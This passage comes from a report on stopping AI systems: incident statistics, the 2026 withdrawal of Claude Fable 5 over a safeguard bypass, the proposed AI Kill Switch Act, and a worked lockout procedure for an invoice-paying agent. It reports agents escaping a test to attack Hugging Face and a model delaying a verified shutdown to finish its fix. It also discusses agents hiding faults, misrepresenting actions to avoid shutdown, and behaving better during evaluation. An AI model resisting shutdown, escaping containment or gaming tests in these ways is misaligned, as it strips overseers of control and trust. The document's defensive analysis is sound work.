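Perez also had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, using a protocol fixed in advance. About 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept in the final analysis involved no stop.

Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the analysis found that the main thing missing for informational, economic and societal harms was the legal or institutional authority to stop the system. For physical harms and AI agents, it was the technical means.

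The 80% figure doesn't measure how often people fail to stop a dangerous system. It covers incidents in which AI did harm, so it probably excludes stops that came early enough to prevent all harm. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of injured workers had the same limitation. Some harms, such as a false accusation that spreads as soon as it appears, are also over before anyone could intervene. In other cases, the account may omit that someone stopped the system. Two models that read such an account would make the same mistake, so their agreement is little protection against it.

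The excluded incidents matter less, because even if all of the roughly 190 had involved a stop, about 69% of incidents would still have had none. The findings about what was missing are less certain, because they depend on judging a stop that never happened.

An accident that Perez describes shows that the authority and technical means to stop a system may also not be enough. Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and a few tried to help, but none pressed the marked stop button beside them, though anyone was free to do so. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. A rule that lets everybody stop a system may therefore work better if it also makes one person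 responsible for stopping it.

Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully covers how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, and when the system may resume.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

The US government and Anthropic had to settle the last of these points during a stop in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a limited number of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

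On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. According to *The Law of Stop*, the government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The company objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

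Access returned in stages, ending when Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the demonstrated bypass.

The withdrawal went much further than the order required because Anthropic had no narrower way to comply. In Wanda Holbrook's accident, the stop was too narrow, and her request to enter one zone left a dangerous robot running in another. In both cases, the available control didn't match what someone needed to stop.

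A factory decides in advance what must happen before a locked machine can run again. For Fable 5, the order was unpublished and no existing rule set the conditions for its return. Blocking the demonstrated bypass was a reasonable condition, because engineers could test whether the block worked. But it didn't settle whether a similar bypass would lead to another withdrawal. Customers had no return date to plan around, and any agent running on the model lost access at whatever point it had reached in its task.

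### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but had no control over the agents.

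Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that the U.S. Congress lists as H.R. 9917. Lieu's text of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, so its drafting began before the disclosure. It applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to:

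- stop the model from producing output;
- cut off all users;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one ability or moving work to an earlier version. These could be useful where a sudden shutdown would disrupt a power grid or hospital.

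After a "covered incident", the Secretary could order a company to use any of the four measures. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the government would then check. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

Covered incidents include loss of control, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction also counts, even if it does no harm. The bill doesn't define interference, so it matters legally whether a system misread an instruction or resisted it. If every failure to stop counted, a company whose agents received 10,000 shutdown instructions a day and missed 1% of them would have to report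 100 incidents a day. Counting only deliberate obstruction would require someone to establish why the model carried on, which was difficult even in controlled tests.

The definition also excludes events during "structured testing". It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would meet the definition, because the agents were taking part in a test but had left its controlled environment. The June order against Fable 5 might not have met the conditions, because a way around a model's safeguards is not in itself one of the listed incidents.

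The text sets no conditions for restarting a stopped system. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force, and five days without an answer would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The court could decide whether the order was justified, but a company that accepts the order still needs to know what repair would end it.

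| | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the system | Workers, and a remote supervisor for some mobile machines | The people overseeing it | The company, including on a government order |
| What must be preserved | Data on safety decisions, for self-evolving machines | Not covered | Model weights and operating data |
| When it may restart | After a deliberate action, or automatically if this creates no hazard | Not covered | Not covered |

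A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu expects developers who can shut down their agents to release products faster and win customers in higher-stakes markets. If so, some companies would build shutdown controls anyway, and the AI Kill Switch bill would matter most for the rest. In his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu cites continuing attacks by AI agents as a reason for urgency. Congress had enacted no law on stopping AI systems by early October, according to *The Law of Stop*. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

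### Company rules for models

These laws mostly concern the controls around an AI system, but developers can also write rules for how the model itself should respond when someone uses those controls. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the code ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

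In tests by Biyani and colleagues, Kimi K3 put off a verified shutdown because it had not yet submitted its fix. In cases like this, Microsoft's draft rule about failing a task would require the model to stop and leave the fix unsubmitted.

Anthropic told Axios in November 2026 that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the company asks the model not to undermine the ability of those responsible for it to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may disagree openly and refuse work it considers wrong, but it must not resist through deception or sabotage. Permission to refuse a task therefore doesn't include permission to continue one after a legitimate order to stop.

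A published rule doesn't guarantee that training has made a model follow it. Claude Fable 5 came out after the constitution, yet it often failed to stop in Biyani and colleagues' command-line tests when it had no signature system. Training also can't help if a stop order reaches the model only after the run has ended, as can happen with some OpenClaw settings.

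## A lockout procedure for an AI agent, worked through

A company can build much of a lockout procedure for an AI agent from published guidance. A companion report in the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles for managing agents. One of them, interruptibility, is that people should be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent should not be able to tamper with the means of doing so.

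More detailed advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries co-wrote. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives general advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* and applies it to OpenClaw in its *Case Study* (2026).

The guidance has less detail on what happens after the stop. Bengio and colleagues leave agent retirement to future work, including how to revoke an agent's credentials, end its sub-agents and preserve evidence. A company repairing an agent has to do the same things, so some of the steps below come from factory lockout instead.

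### An agent that pays twice

Suppose a company's agent reads supplier invoices from email and pays them. One of its two sub-agents checks each invoice against the purchase order. The other submits payments to a payment service, which sends them to the bank in order, at 20 a minute. If a payment isn't confirmed within 15 minutes, the payment sub-agent submits it again.

This works for batches of up to 300 payments, which take 15 minutes or less. Near the end of the month, a batch of 350 leaves 50 payments waiting after 15 minutes. The sub-agent resubmits them, and 50 suppliers receive their money twice.

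The next day's batch, submitted at 9:45, has 500 payments. By 10:00 the service has paid 300, and the sub-agent resubmits the 200 still in the queue, which now holds 400. Moments later, a clerk presses the agent's stop button after hearing from a supplier about a double payment, though nobody knows the cause yet.

If the button stops only the agents, the rest of the system carries on:

| Time | What happens |
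|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agents halt, with 400 payments in the queue |
| 10:00 to 10:10 | The service pays the 200 originals |
| 10:10 to 10:20 | The service pays the 200 duplicates |
| 11:00 | The agents' newest access tokens expire, 60 minutes after issue |

The queue and the tokens are like the stored energy in a press, except that compressed air usually stays in its cylinder until something releases it, while the queue empties by itself. A worker at a press might leave the air lines until later, but the company has to hold the queue before it cuts off access, so the stop button should hold the queue as well.

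The Australian Signals Directorate advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out this task. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. Approving 500 payments at ten seconds each would take 83 minutes, and it would catch these duplicates only if each submission needed its own approval, because an approval attached to the invoice would also cover the second payment.

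The table shows where each step of the procedure comes from:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Hold the queue and notify people | Inferred from factory lockout |
| Halt the agents from outside | Bengio and colleagues |
| Revoke access where it is issued | Australian Signals Directorate and IMDA, in part |
| Give each maintainer a separate hold | Inferred from factory lockout |
| Clear what is still in motion | Bengio and colleagues, in part |
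| Verify with a harmless action | IMDA |
| Diagnose in a limited mode | IMDA, in part; otherwise inferred from robot cells |
| Repair and test | IMDA |
| Restart by a deliberate act | Inferred from factory lockout |

### Halting the agents and keeping the evidence

The clerk notifies the accounts staff, who might otherwise pay the missing invoices by hand, and the engineers, who might restart a program that seems to have crashed. Some servers restart crashed programs automatically, so the engineers also have to turn this off for these agents.

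The stop has to reach the sub-agents. If the payment sub-agent kept running while the queue was on hold, it would mistake the hold for a delay at the bank and submit the 200 payments again at 10:15. Bengio and colleagues recommend building the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning.

They also recommend milder measures, such as slowing an agent down before stopping it, but that could backfire here. If the clerk had slowed the payment service to two payments a minute at 9:50, 380 payments would have been waiting at 10:00 instead of 200, and the sub-agent would have resubmitted all of them. Slowing the agent's submissions would be safer than slowing the service that confirms them.

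Before anyone switches the agents off completely, the company needs to save whatever the repair will require:

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| The full message history | A summary may omit the instruction that caused the fault |
| Instructions, settings and model version | Engineers can rebuild the same agent for testing |
| Submitted payments, with times | Staff can compare them with the payment service's records |
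| Delegated tasks and sub-agent identities | Engineers can find work that is still running |
| The latest access tokens, in a secure store | Engineers can test whether revocation worked |

If saving all this took half an hour, someone would be tempted to leave the agent running, just as employers objected to lockout because it erased a robot's programs. It is better to save the agent's state automatically as it works. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes LangGraph, a framework that does this through checkpoints. With a checkpoint after every action, switching the agent off would lose very little.

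The logs need similar preparation. OpenClaw writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears whenever it restarts, so IMDA recommends redirecting them to permanent storage. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents should have no write access to logs. This prevents an agent from deleting the record of its own fault, by mistake or otherwise.

### Cutting off access

An access token is a temporary pass that a program sends with each request. The payment sub-agent received its latest token just before the stop. If the company revokes that token at the server that issued it, the effect depends on how the payment service checks tokens.

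If the service checks each request with the issuing server, it will refuse the next one. But some services check only the token's digital signature and contents, including the expiry time. Such a token keeps working until it expires, even if someone has disabled the account (API Evangelist, 2026). In that case, the sub-agent would keep its access until 11:00.

*Revoking Access*, a guide for developers, describes two remedies. The company can issue very short-lived tokens, or it can send the service a list of revoked ones. Five-minute tokens would end access by 10:05, but the agents would have to renew them 12 times as often. IMDA suggests routing the agent's requests through a proxy, a separate program that adds the real credentials, so that the agent never holds them. Blocking the agent at the proxy would cut off its access immediately.

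The company also has to revoke the sub-agents' tokens. Under IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, an internet standard, revoking one token can also cancel others that came from the same authorisation, but a sub-agent that obtained its access separately would keep it. IETF's *Global Token Revocation*, a February 2026 draft, describes a single command that revokes all of a user's tokens and blocks new ones until the user logs in again. That could cover all three agents if they shared an account, although an agent with its own login key might log in again.

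Separate holds would prevent this. The issuing server would give the agents no access while any hold remained, and only the person who placed a hold could remove it. The engineer looking for the fault and the clerk sorting out the queue would each place one. If the engineer finished at 14:00 and the clerk was still working, the agents would stay locked out. Requiring any two people to approve a restart would protect the clerk less, because two colleagues could approve it without knowing that the clerk had not finished.

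These holds are software, and an administrator might be able to delete one, so they are closer to the trapped key at Nucor than to a padlock on a main switch. The company has to test them as a system. The company could also ask its bank to block the agents' account, which would create a hold that its own administrators could not remove.

### Clearing the queue and testing the lockout

The clerk compares the 400 held payments with the invoices and the bank's records, cancels the 200 duplicates, and then takes ten minutes to release the 200 originals using the clerk's own access. Cancelling all 400 would be closer to draining an air line, but it would leave 200 suppliers unpaid. The queue can be held safely only until the first payment becomes overdue.

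Bengio and colleagues describe a Google Cloud proposal to bundle an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. Bundling would let the clerk cancel the whole 10:00 resubmission in one step. It would not recover the 50 duplicate payments from the day before, because that money has left the company. The company would have to ask the suppliers for refunds or deduct the amounts from their next invoices.

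The engineer then checks that the agents are locked out. IMDA recommends testing controls by attempting actions they should prevent, because a restriction that appears in the settings may not be in force. The engineer could use the agents' access to try to send one cent to another of the company's accounts. The payment service should refuse the payment.

The engineer has to make sure that the service refuses the payment for the right reason. Two mistakes could give false reassurance, much like trying to start a press while its door is open:

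- The test payment may contain an error, such as a wrong account number, that would make the service refuse it anyway. The clerk can check this by sending the same payment with the clerk's own access, which should succeed.
- The engineer may test only whether the agents can get a new token. Their old tokens could still work until 11:00, so the test has to use those as well.

The engineer repeats the test for every system that each agent can reach. An agent that can no longer make payments may still be able to email suppliers.

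### A diagnostic mode

Finding the fault requires running the agent, just as some robot faults appear only with the power on. A company has an advantage over a factory here, because it can run a copy of the agent with test accounts while the original stays locked out. The controls can follow those of a robot's manual mode:

| Robot cell | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| A key switch selects manual mode | The copy's credentials work only on test accounts |
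| The arm moves at no more than 250 mm per second | The copy can make 20 payments per session, of up to one dollar each |
| The technician must keep holding the enabling device | The engineer must approve each payment within 30 seconds, or the session stops |
| Only the technician can start a movement | The copy accepts instructions only from the engineer |
| The emergency stop overrides everything else | A stop control outside the copy ends the session |

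The approval has to expire so the agent stops if the engineer walks away. The test payment service should enforce the expiry, because IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" an approval rule that exists only in its instructions. The limit of 20 payments also keeps the approvals manageable. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic and Perplexity have identified approval fatigue, in which people get used to the prompts and stop reading them.

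Dayos, an automation company, already separates diagnosis from action for some internal IT requests. According to IMDA, the company divides the requests its agent handles by risk. For about 30% of them, such as failed connections between systems, the agent examines the logs and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve the fix before anything happens. This agent diagnoses other systems, so it is easier to supervise than one that helps to diagnose itself.

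The engineer starts with two possible causes. The agent may treat payment reminders as new invoices, or the payment sub-agent may resubmit pending payments. To test the first, the engineer sends the copy an invoice followed by a reminder, and the copy pays once.

The second is harder to test because the low limits hide the fault. Even 20 payments clear in a minute, so none waits long enough for the sub-agent to resubmit it. A robot technician would switch to manual high-speed mode, but the engineer can more safely make the test service delay its confirmation by 16 minutes. The sub-agent then resubmits the payment after 15 minutes.

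### Repair and restart

The engineer updates the sub-agent's instructions so that it checks a payment's status before resubmitting it, and changes the payment service so that it rejects a second payment for the same supplier, invoice number and amount.

The second change is more reliable because the rule in the payment service doesn't depend on how the model responds. IMDA prefers fixed limits to instructions, and recommends repeating tests because an agent may respond differently to the same input. If the new instructions still failed once in 20 runs, they would pass ten tests in a row about 60% of the time. The engineer still has to check that the rule allows legitimate payments, such as two instalments of the same invoice.

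IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refined instructions, and a stricter one for changes that affect high-stakes decisions. The company should give this change the stricter review, even if it is only one sentence long, because it affects whether the company makes the same payment twice.

If the engineer restarted the agents from the saved state exactly as it was at 10:00, the payment sub-agent would find 200 payments without a confirmation. It might submit them all again, much as the driverless forklift resumed its task once the plastic was gone. The new rule should reject these payments, but the engineer should also mark each one as paid or cancelled before the agents start.

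IMDA recommends rebuilding an agent from a clean copy after anomalous behaviour, rather than just restarting it. It adds that the agent's long-term memory and connected services may also need checking. The company then treats the saved state mainly as evidence and restores only the parts it has checked.

After the engineer and the clerk have removed their holds, the agents stay stopped until a named person tells the accounts staff and then gives the start command. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) also proposes that an accountable person authorise recovery after a safe stop, but nobody has built or tested its design. The company should closely watch the first batch of more than 300 payments, because smaller batches never produced the fault.

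### Where an agent differs from a machine

Unlike a press, an agent can have copies, so locking out one may leave another running, for example a test version that a developer left on another server with its own credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any that are missing from it. That would stop an unregistered copy from using the company's systems, but not from acting through someone else's.

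Sub-agents raise a similar problem, especially if they create more sub-agents. IMDA notes that current identity systems have difficulty with such chains. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends recording each delegation and giving it an expiry time, so that forgotten ones eventually lapse. A corrigible agent would create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. It would also need to tell its operators about them. Neither safeguard helps if a person made the copy, so the company still needs the registry.

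Other systems may also depend on the agent. Suppose a second agent forecasts the company's cash balance from the list of scheduled payments. When the list stops changing, its forecast may assume that the company owes nothing more. Someone therefore has to tell the owners of such systems about the stop. People may also have to take over the stopped agent's work, and IMDA warns that staff can lose the skills to do so. At three minutes per invoice, paying 500 invoices by hand would take 25 hours, which would put the engineer under pressure to restart the agent early.

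An agent could make this easier by keeping its work ready for someone else to take over at any time. It has to plan for being stopped without gaining a reason to avoid or cause the stop. The usual criteria for corrigibility don't require this preparation, and a safely interruptible agent learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it.

Diagnosis also differs because an agent can supply much of the evidence about its own fault. If the engineer asks why it paid twice, the agent will probably give a plausible explanation, which may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite research by Anthropic showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may also misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown.

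The engineer should therefore compare the agent's account with records it can't change. If the agent reports 500 payments that morning and the payment service recorded 700 submissions, the difference points to the fault. This step requires one property of corrigibility, that the agent doesn't deceive or manipulate the people correcting it. But even an honest agent can be mistaken about itself, so the engineer still needs the independent records.

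The comparison is weakest for an agent that can reason about the procedure. Telling staff about a lockout has no effect on a press, but this agent reads the company's email and could learn about the lockout from it. If its goal were to pay every invoice on time, it might learn that it gets stopped after complaints about duplicates, and so delay passing them on. It might also recognise the test accounts and follow its instructions more carefully there than in normal use. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations.

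The company can keep its notices out of the agent's inbox and make the test accounts resemble real ones, but a capable agent may still notice that it is in diagnostic mode. The lockout works even then, because the payment service rejects the agent's requests whatever the agent knows. The diagnosis is more vulnerable, because an agent that behaves well only in diagnostic mode could pass every test and return to work with the fault still there.

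Closing this gap would take an agent that has no reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown, which proposals such as utility indifference aim to produce. The agent would also have to behave the same way whether or not it expects to be tested. Bengio and colleagues state that their principles cover agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and not agents that work as engineered but pursue the wrong goals.
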